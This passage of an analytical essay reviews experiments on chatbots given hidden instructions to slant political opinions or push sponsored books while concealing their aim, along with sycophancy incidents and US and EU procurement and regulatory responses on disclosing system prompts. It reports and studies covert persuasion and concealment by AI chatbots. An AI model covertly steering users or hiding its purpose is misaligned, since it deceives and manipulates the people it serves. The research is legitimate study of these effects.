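However, the two conditions differed in more than where the information appeared. The system prompt also included an instruction to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", which the user's message did not. Claude may have attacked centrists because of that instruction rather than the information's position. The study is therefore better evidence for the effect of one added sentence than for any special power of the system prompt.

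The effect appeared in decisions as well as descriptions. In one of 40 ranking tasks, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked four candidates for an organ transplant. When the system prompt described the user as Black, the model answered in a caricature of Black American speech. It also swapped the second and third candidates from the order it gave when the user stated the same information in a message.

*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports a similar sensitivity on political questions. Under the usual test prompts, all six models answered more like Democrats than Republicans. When the prompt identified the user as conservative, that lean collapsed and in several cases reversed, while identifying the user as progressive changed almost nothing. These cues described the user and were not company instructions, but the result still affects how to read the Times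 test, because even a bare survey question carries cues about who is asking. The reporters asked the same questions each time, so they could detect changes between prompts, but their results are weaker evidence of where Grok stood politically with ordinary users.

### Chatbots with orders to persuade

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested whether slanted answers affect people by randomly assigning 299 American Democrats and Republicans to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot based on GPT-3.5. Software put a hidden prefix before each message to create the slant, and for specific topics the prefix also specified which side the model should take.

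In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, and could revise their budget after talking to the chatbot. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal one raised education by 5.0 and cut public safety by 6.6. The slanted chatbots used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but stressed different considerations, such as citizens' safety or a more equitable society.

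About 54% of the participants with a slanted chatbot recognised the bias, and their opinions seemed to shift as much as those of participants who did not. This is weak evidence that noticing the bias gives no protection, because it comes from fewer than 200 people and the researchers could not randomly assign who noticed. The most heavily slanted conversations may have been both the easiest to notice and the most persuasive, which would hide a real benefit of noticing.

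*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation with a model trying to change their minds. With the plain instruction "Be as persuasive as you can", the models moved opinions by 8.34 points compared with a control group. An instruction to argue with facts and evidence raised that to 10.60 points. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

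When instructed to use information, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling another model to fabricate information did not significantly increase persuasion, so the false claims may be a side effect of making more claims rather than the reason the instruction works.

A change in training, even an unannounced one, can affect readers more than a carefully written instruction. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in OpenAI's post-training were 3.50 points apart in persuasiveness, while the best instruction gained 2.29 points over the plain one. The more persuasive version dated from March 27, 2025, close to the date of the version OpenAI restored after the sycophancy episode.

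### An instruction that waits for an opening

Participants in such studies get paid to discuss a political subject with a chatbot, something few people do in ordinary life. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) therefore built their own general assistant, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and had 3,160 registered American voters use it for four weeks. They then added a hidden instruction for 1,422 of the voters and left it in place for eight weeks.

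The instruction made the model take the side opposite the user's on universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. When a conversation touched on jobs, taxes, automation or poverty, the model was to add one or two sentences for its side "as a natural continuation, not a lecture". It was to do this at most once per conversation, and not at all if no opening arose.

After eight weeks, opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Another 632 participants used the ordinary assistant throughout and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. Velez and colleagues treated one survey item as a ballot proposal for $1,500 a month and estimated that the hidden instruction would have shifted 1% of votes and the open argument 21%. The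 uncertainty range for the first estimate runs from a loss of 1.6 percentage points to a gain of 3.7, so the instruction may not have shifted any votes.

This is partly because the assistant had few opportunities to argue for basic income. It brought up the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants never encountered it. Exposure would have been lower if the researchers had not added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics after five weeks. But the views of people who did get the argument shifted by only about 0.068 standard deviations, and those whose habits gave the assistant more openings were no more persuaded. Even the users the argument reached saw fairly little about basic income, since the passages naming it had a median length of 54 words per conversation, against 212 in the open argument.

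The instruction also worked better in favor of basic income than against it, although the researchers had refined it with an automated method and the two versions differed only in the words stating which side to take. Users averaged 3.0 conversations mentioning basic income under the supportive version and 1.8 under the opposed one. Under the opposed version, the chatbot often conceded the policy's benefits before expressing doubts. A company that edits a prompt with less testing can't be sure of getting the slant it wants.

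A smaller experiment in the same study found a larger effect. In the third week, before the main test, researchers paid users to discuss social media with the assistant, which had a hidden instruction either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable instruction moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, roughly five times the effect of the basic income instruction, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. Covert instructions seem to work much better when users raise the subject themselves. Grok's February rule was closer to this situation, since it applied when people asked who spread misinformation.

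In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) randomly marked a fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 people choose a book to receive. With a search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, about what chance would produce. With a chatbot instructed to push sponsored books, 61.2% did. When the chatbot was also instructed to hide its aim, the figure was 40.7%, and only 14.6% of participants in that group reported noticing any bias.

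Concealment therefore removed about half of the gain over chance, but the sponsored books' share still doubled. The experiment shows that a hidden commercial instruction can work well when the user wants a recommendation. It does not show that a chatbot could sell people something expensive, and most people feel less strongly about which e-book to read than about taxes.

### Labels and warnings

Showing users a chatbot's hidden instructions halved its effect on their opinions in an experiment with 1,500 British adults, reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026). The chatbot was instructed to persuade people with facts without revealing that it was doing so. It moved opinions by 12.6 points out of 100 in the group that saw no notice, and by practically the same amount, 13.1 points, in the group that saw a prominent "AI-generated" label. In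 a third group, the label also showed the chatbot's actual instructions, including the order to conceal its purpose, and the shift fell to 6.3 points.

The label probably failed because it gave participants no new information. At least 98% of every group said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI. The researchers had also introduced the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, a hint that ordinary chatbot users don't get. Disclosure might help more where people expect a neutral assistant.

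Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a published prompt, but its conditions were unusually favourable. Participants saw a card with the few relevant lines just before the chat. A person who asks Grok a question on X would have to know that xAI has a GitHub page, find the right file and pick out one sentence.

A general warning may work nearly as well as one that discloses a chatbot's particular slant. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, showed some of their 3,208 American participants a short text explaining that models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. Warnings cut the change in opinion by 48.1% on average. Adding which way the chatbot would argue did not significantly increase the benefit. The warnings also did not significantly lower people's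 trust in AI generally, though the researchers did not test whether they would make people resist accurate information. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found that suspicion of political bias also weakens a chatbot's influence. One of their warnings said the model might reflect the ideology of the party the participant opposed.

Disclosure had less encouraging results in the book study. Salvi and colleagues told some participants that the chatbot would promote certain books, and marked those books "Sponsored". Of these participants, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, not significantly fewer than the 61.2% who did so without disclosure. Shoppers are used to such labels, which identify the paid product but don't warn that the chatbot's whole description of it may be slanted. Some participants may also have liked the book and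 not minded who was promoting it. After the researchers explained the experiment, the share of participants who kept their book instead of taking a dollar was only about 5 percentage points lower.

All of these notices appeared before or during a single short session. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that people may stop paying attention when they see the same disclosure repeatedly.

### Crude and subtle edits

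Velez and colleagues open their paper with Grok's "white genocide" replies of May 2025, which came from an edit so crude that users noticed it within hours. To avoid a similarly obvious result, the researchers told their assistant to wait for an opening to mention basic income. They also had a second model look for mentions that seemed forced, and deleted those that came in a reply's closing paragraph.

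Their users still rated the assistant as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them (by 0.12 to 0.13 points on a five-point scale) and were slightly less willing to recommend it. Researchers can detect differences this small only by comparing the average ratings of hundreds of people with and without the instruction. No single screenshot could have proved them, unlike the ones people posted of Grok's replies about South Africa.

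Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would find it hard to persuade people both effectively and secretly by changing instructions alone, because making the chatbot argue harder or more often would expose the effort. They also think outside audits could catch a covert effort, since it must appear in what the chatbot says. *Don't Change My View* (2025) tried an audit method on Grok 4's real prompt and a version rewritten to favour a conservative Christian worldview, and the method appeared to work on prompts of that length.

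This is convincing for a subject that users rarely raise. In the field experiment, abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%. It is less convincing when the instruction applies to what the user wants to know, as with the book buyers and Grok's February rule. Such an instruction can work without the chatbot raising the subject unprompted, which is what exposed the May edit.

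A conversation in a study also differs from a stray reply on X. Conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments lasted nine minutes on average. *Asking Grok* (2026) found that the median Grok reply got 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. Short texts can persuade too. Hackenburg and colleagues' figures imply that a 200-word message moved opinions by about 7 points, but the researchers paid people to read it. The worst Grok replies reached far more people than the median one, though many probably saw them as screenshots in stories about a malfunction, which would have served as a warning.

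None of these studies measured how a real incident affected its audience, and there seems to be no such measurement for Gemini's pictures, Grok's posts, GPT-4o's flattery or WhatsApp's notes. The experiments make it plausible that subtle instructions can influence people, but they don't show how much these incidents did. The effect would depend on how many people saw the answers, whether they had asked about the subject, and how much they trusted the chatbot.

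The persuasion experiments also used chatbots that argued for or recommended something, whereas Grok's February rule and WhatsApp's note about regulators removed information. Never hearing of a regulator may not change any opinion that a survey could detect. To measure the effect of WhatsApp's note, a researcher would have to include it in the chatbot's instructions for a random half of the users who had lost their phones, omit it for the rest, and count how many in each group complained to a data protection authority.

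## What governments and regulators did in response

Governments can demand to see a chatbot's hidden instructions, which researchers have to infer, or refuse to buy the chatbot if its maker keeps them secret. In the United States, the federal government relied mainly on its power as a buyer. Gemini's pictures helped prompt an executive order in 2025, and the purchasing rules that followed let federal agencies ask for a chatbot's system prompt. Grok's posts led to letters from Congress, a court order in Turkey and a complaint from Poland. State attorneys general wrote to the industry about sycophancy. There is no public record of a government fining a company over the hidden instructions in any of these incidents.

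### An order that began with pictures

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on July 23, 2025. In it, he gave three examples of what he called ideological bias. One major model had changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in images. Another had refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for people of other races. A third had asserted that a user should not misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The first two examples match the complaints about Gemini, although he named no company and attributed them to separate models.

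Trump wrote that the first model "was trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy", referring to diversity, equity and inclusion. Outside evidence about Gemini suggests the cause was instead software that rewrote users' requests. An official who accepted Trump's explanation might ask a vendor about its training data but not about what its software adds to a prompt.

The order came 15 days after Grok praised Hitler, but it mentions neither those posts nor the South Africa edit. xAI did not lose government business over either incident at the time. On July 14, the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI and three of its rivals.

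The order covers only language models that federal agencies buy. Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private market, and the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. It therefore did nothing directly for people using the public Gemini app.

Agencies may buy only models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The first requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second bars them from manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find out about them.

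System prompts are relevant to that last exception because the order told the White House budget office to let vendors be transparent about ideological judgments by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents. Vendors may therefore disclose their system prompts, but the order doesn't require them to.

It is also unclear how much a vendor can excuse by disclosing its instructions. Suppose a vendor tells its chatbot to favour free trade and gives the agency a copy of that instruction. The vendor has disclosed the judgment, but the chatbot is still not the "neutral, nonpartisan" tool that the same principle requires. And if the agency just keeps the copy in a purchasing file, the employees who use the chatbot can't readily see the instruction.

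### What a federal buyer can ask to see

The budget office issued its guidance, M-26-04, on December 11, 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to ask every language model vendor for an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model or its data, user guides, and a way to report bad answers. These required items do not include system prompts.

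They are among the further details an agency may request if it decides its planned use requires them. Vought singled out instructions on how a model responds when information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. Grok's February rule fits that description because it determined which sources the model would discard when sources disagreed about Musk. An agency would have found the rule only if it had asked during the few days the rule was in force.

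Agencies can also ask companies that resell or adapt another developer's model which system prompts and filters they have added. This helps with what Neumann and colleagues call a prompt stack. But Vought acknowledged that what a reseller can supply depends on whether the original developer is willing to cooperate.

Agencies need to apply the guidance to image generators only "where practicable", even though images were the order's first example. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

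The Department of Energy went further than the minimum. Its standard contract clause, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), requires contractors to provide, on request, information "sufficient to describe" any system prompts that materially affect the model's behaviour. A contractor could argue that a summary is enough. For example, describing Grok's rule as "guidance on choosing sources" would be true but would hide the problem.

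The same clause requires advance written notice of material changes to the model's architecture, training data, safety policies or content-moderation settings, if the changes are likely to affect its neutrality or accuracy. The list does not include system prompts. A contractor might reasonably treat some prompt edits as changes to a safety policy, but a line protecting the company's owner would be hard to classify that way. A company also could not give advance notice of an edit it did not know an employee was making.

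If a contractor breaks the clause and fails to correct the problem, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or end the contract. Ordinary users have no remedies this strong. However, the clause does not yet apply to the management and operating contracts under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, took longer to settle its wording. Its March 2026 draft asked contractors to make commercial efforts to follow the two principles. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the June draft removed that qualification and required contractors to ensure that their systems complied. In August, Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry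 concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of the draft.

The final version of the GSA policy dropped most of the language about "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan judgments. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model respond factually and acknowledge uncertainty. They also have seven days to tell the government about a change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers less truthful.

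This notice rule suits hidden instructions better than the Energy Department's because it depends on a change's effect. A prompt edit counts if it makes the answers more biased, whatever the company calls it. The contractor still has to notice the effect, which can be difficult. Anthropic, for example, tested its word limit for Claude Code for weeks before release without finding the harm. Seven days is also longer than either the South Africa edit or the July fault lasted, so an agency might receive a notice only after the biased answers had stopped. The notice would still give the agency a dated record to compare with the company's later account.

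GSA also reserved the right to run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content", among other things. Such a test could easily have caught Grok's remarks about South Africa in answers about baseball. It would have been less likely to catch the February rule, which added no unrelated opinions.

The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, with formal rulemaking still to follow. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, adds that contractors must report material violations of the clause within 72 hours. If the government ends a contract because of a contractor's failure, the clause caps the contractor's liability for the cost of removing the system at 25% of the affected order.

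The Pentagon published its own templates the same week. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that compliance with the order and the budget office's memo is mandatory, but each office buying a model selects the appropriate transparency requirements. One office could therefore ask for a system prompt while another, buying the same model for a different job, accepted the standard documents.

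In late 2026, a vendor must disclose its system prompt to a federal agency only if the agency asks for it or requires it in a contract, and even then the public need not see it. Hickok (2026), in Lawfare, criticised the budget office's memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies should amend those contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them, so a long contract could run for some time without any of these terms.

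### Letters from lawmakers and prosecutors

In March 2024, Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to Google's parent company to request documents about Gemini. He was investigating whether the Biden administration had pressed technology companies to restrict speech. His inquiry took in the dispute over Gemini's pictures, although Google had attributed the problem to its own error.

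xAI gave a more useful answer to the congressional letter about Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025. The explanation came from a named company officer, head of legal affairs Lily Lim, but she did not identify who had approved the code update, and the exchange led to no penalty.

In December 2025, several dozen state attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, about the effects of "sycophantic and delusional outputs" on users. They asked for safety tests before release, independent audits, published timetables for responding to harmful answers, and direct notice to users who had received such answers. They also wanted outside evaluators to be free to publish their findings without a company's approval.

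Those requests would cover changes in training as well as prompt edits. In GPT-4o's case, a rule limited to system prompts would have revealed the line about matching a user's "vibe" but not the reward signal based on thumbs-up clicks. Notifying users would also have helped, since many people who received bad advice in April 2025 would never have seen OpenAI's post-mortem.

The letter imposed no penalty and created no new law. Attorneys general can sue under existing consumer protection laws, but they would have to show a violation, which is harder to do for excessive praise than for a false statement about a product.

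### Turkey, Poland and the European Commission

On July 9, 2025, the day after Grok's worst posts, a court in Ankara ordered a block on Grok content over the bot's insults to President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and religious values. Prosecutors also opened an investigation. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, so the authorities could act on the posts without establishing which instruction had produced them. The block kept users from seeing the posts but gave them no information about how xAI had configured the bot.

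Poland's digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said his government would report Grok to the European Commission for directing crude abuse at Polish politicians, including Prime Minister Donald Tusk. He wanted an investigation and possibly a fine under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create.

The EU's Digital Services Act lets the European Commission require platforms such as X to explain the design, logic and testing of their algorithmic systems. The Commission could therefore ask for the instructions Grok was using in July 2025, including lines since removed. This gives it better access than the public has through xAI's GitHub page, but the Act does not require X to publish the instructions.

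In January 2026, the Commission opened a formal investigation of Grok over sexualised images, not edited political instructions. There is no public record of a fine resulting from Poland's complaint.

The EU addressed system prompts more directly in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Commission published the code on July 10, 2025, two days after the Grok posts, but independent experts had been drafting it since 2024, so it was not a response to the posts. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, the chapter on safety and security asks companies to report to the Commission's AI Office how they intend the model to behave. The report should include the system prompt and cover which principles the model follows, how it ranks conflicting instructions and which subjects it should refuse.

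This request is clearer than the US budget office's because it doesn't depend on an official deciding to ask. But the report covers a model and its systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers such as help with weapons or loss of control. One model can run under many prompts in many products, and the code doesn't require a new report each time a company edits a prompt. An instruction that lasts an afternoon could therefore be added and removed between two reports.

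OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that covers system prompts. Meta refused to sign. The AI Act still applies to Meta, but the company has not made the code's commitment to hand over a system prompt.

The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Signatories publish a summary of their reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive material. The AI Office may therefore have a chatbot's exact prompt while the chatbot's users have to rely on a leaked copy.

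### Who sees the instructions

Vendors have a reason to answer a federal agency's questions because the agency can refuse to pay. But an agency wants to know whether a product suits its own work, so it has little reason to ask about a consumer chatbot it doesn't buy. It would not have been concerned with Google's rewriting of image requests in the public Gemini app. Vought lists customised system instructions among the controls a vendor can offer, so an agency's version might also have different instructions from the public one, and finding no problem in the agency's prompt wouldn't prove that the consumer app's prompt had none.

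A regulator can investigate a product it does not use and compare a company's public statement with its confidential records. This would have been especially useful in May 2025, when an investigator could have requested the wording of the South Africa edit and the name of the person who made it. But people outside the investigation cannot see those records, so they have to trust the regulator to ask the right questions and report what it finds.

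Publishing instructions lets journalists, competitors and users look for problems that official reviewers missed. A user found Grok's February rule, and a company found WhatsApp's notes. No regulator's response to the notes had been reported. Publication also lets people act while an instruction still affects them. Someone with a lost phone could have complained to the Irish regulator that week, without waiting for an inquiry to finish.

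In the United States, recent agreements have mostly given the government more access. ARI (2026), a coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked Trump in September to release the voluntary framework under which the government reviews frontier models. The signatories objected to a confidential process for giving the government priority access. Their complaint was about the review of powerful new models, not system prompts, but in both cases outsiders can't judge whether officials asked a company the right questions if the questions are secret.

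On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists four layers of protection: controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The commitments are voluntary, and Basu (2026) summed up part of the bargain as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

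The four layers do not settle whether a company must control or audit changes to its system prompts. A company's internal controls could require a second person to approve each prompt edit and a permanent record of it, as with changes to important code. Auditors could then check who made an edit, such as the one at xAI in May 2025, and whether the review worked. If the controls cover only dangerous capabilities in new models, a company could pass its audit without showing anyone its prompt log.

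### Disclosure and political pressure

A government that can read a chatbot's instructions may also try to change them. In *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025), carried by The Star, the Associated Press described the order as the first explicit US attempt to shape the ideological behaviour of AI. The Star warned in its headline that the order would encourage technology companies to censor their chatbots.

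The danger comes mainly from the neutrality test. Trump's order includes concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" in its description of DEI. If a federal employee asks a chatbot to summarise research on hiring discrimination, an accurate answer may have to discuss both concepts, but a vendor worried about its contract might tell the model to avoid them. The "truth-seeking" principle would count against that instruction, but the vendor would have to guess which principle an official would enforce.

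Companies often sell one underlying model to many customers. If it is cheaper to make the same adjustment for everyone, an instruction written to satisfy a federal buyer could also reach the public chatbot. A government policy that officially applies only to purchasing would then affect ordinary users. The order does not require this, and a vendor could keep a separate government prompt, but users could not easily tell whether it had.

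The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) and three other civil liberties groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Upturn, asked GSA to remove the "ill-defined" requirements from its draft. GSA largely did so, which suggests public comment had some effect, though companies had also pressed for changes. The final clause still lets the government suspend a model at any time and test it for "other factors determined by the Government", so a vendor cannot know in advance everything it will be judged on.

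Supporters of the rules can reply that every buyer sets conditions, and that a government has better reason than most to reject a hidden political slant. A chatbot that answers questions about public benefits should not favour a party, and officials can't check for this if the vendor won't say what instructions it gave the model. The order's disclosure option also gives companies some freedom in their approach. The budget office softened the wording slightly, dropping "such as DEI" when it restated the ban on ideological dogmas.

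An agency could require companies to show users a chatbot's exact prompt and a dated record of changes without testing for neutrality or deciding which political answers are acceptable. Officials could still pressure a company after reading the prompt, but the public would have a chance to see what changed afterwards. If only officials received the prompt, they could ask the company to change it without anyone else knowing.

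Under the budget office's list of further disclosures, agencies can ask a vendor about changes made to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government, which would cover the EU, Turkey and California. The list has no matching item for changes made at the US federal government's request.
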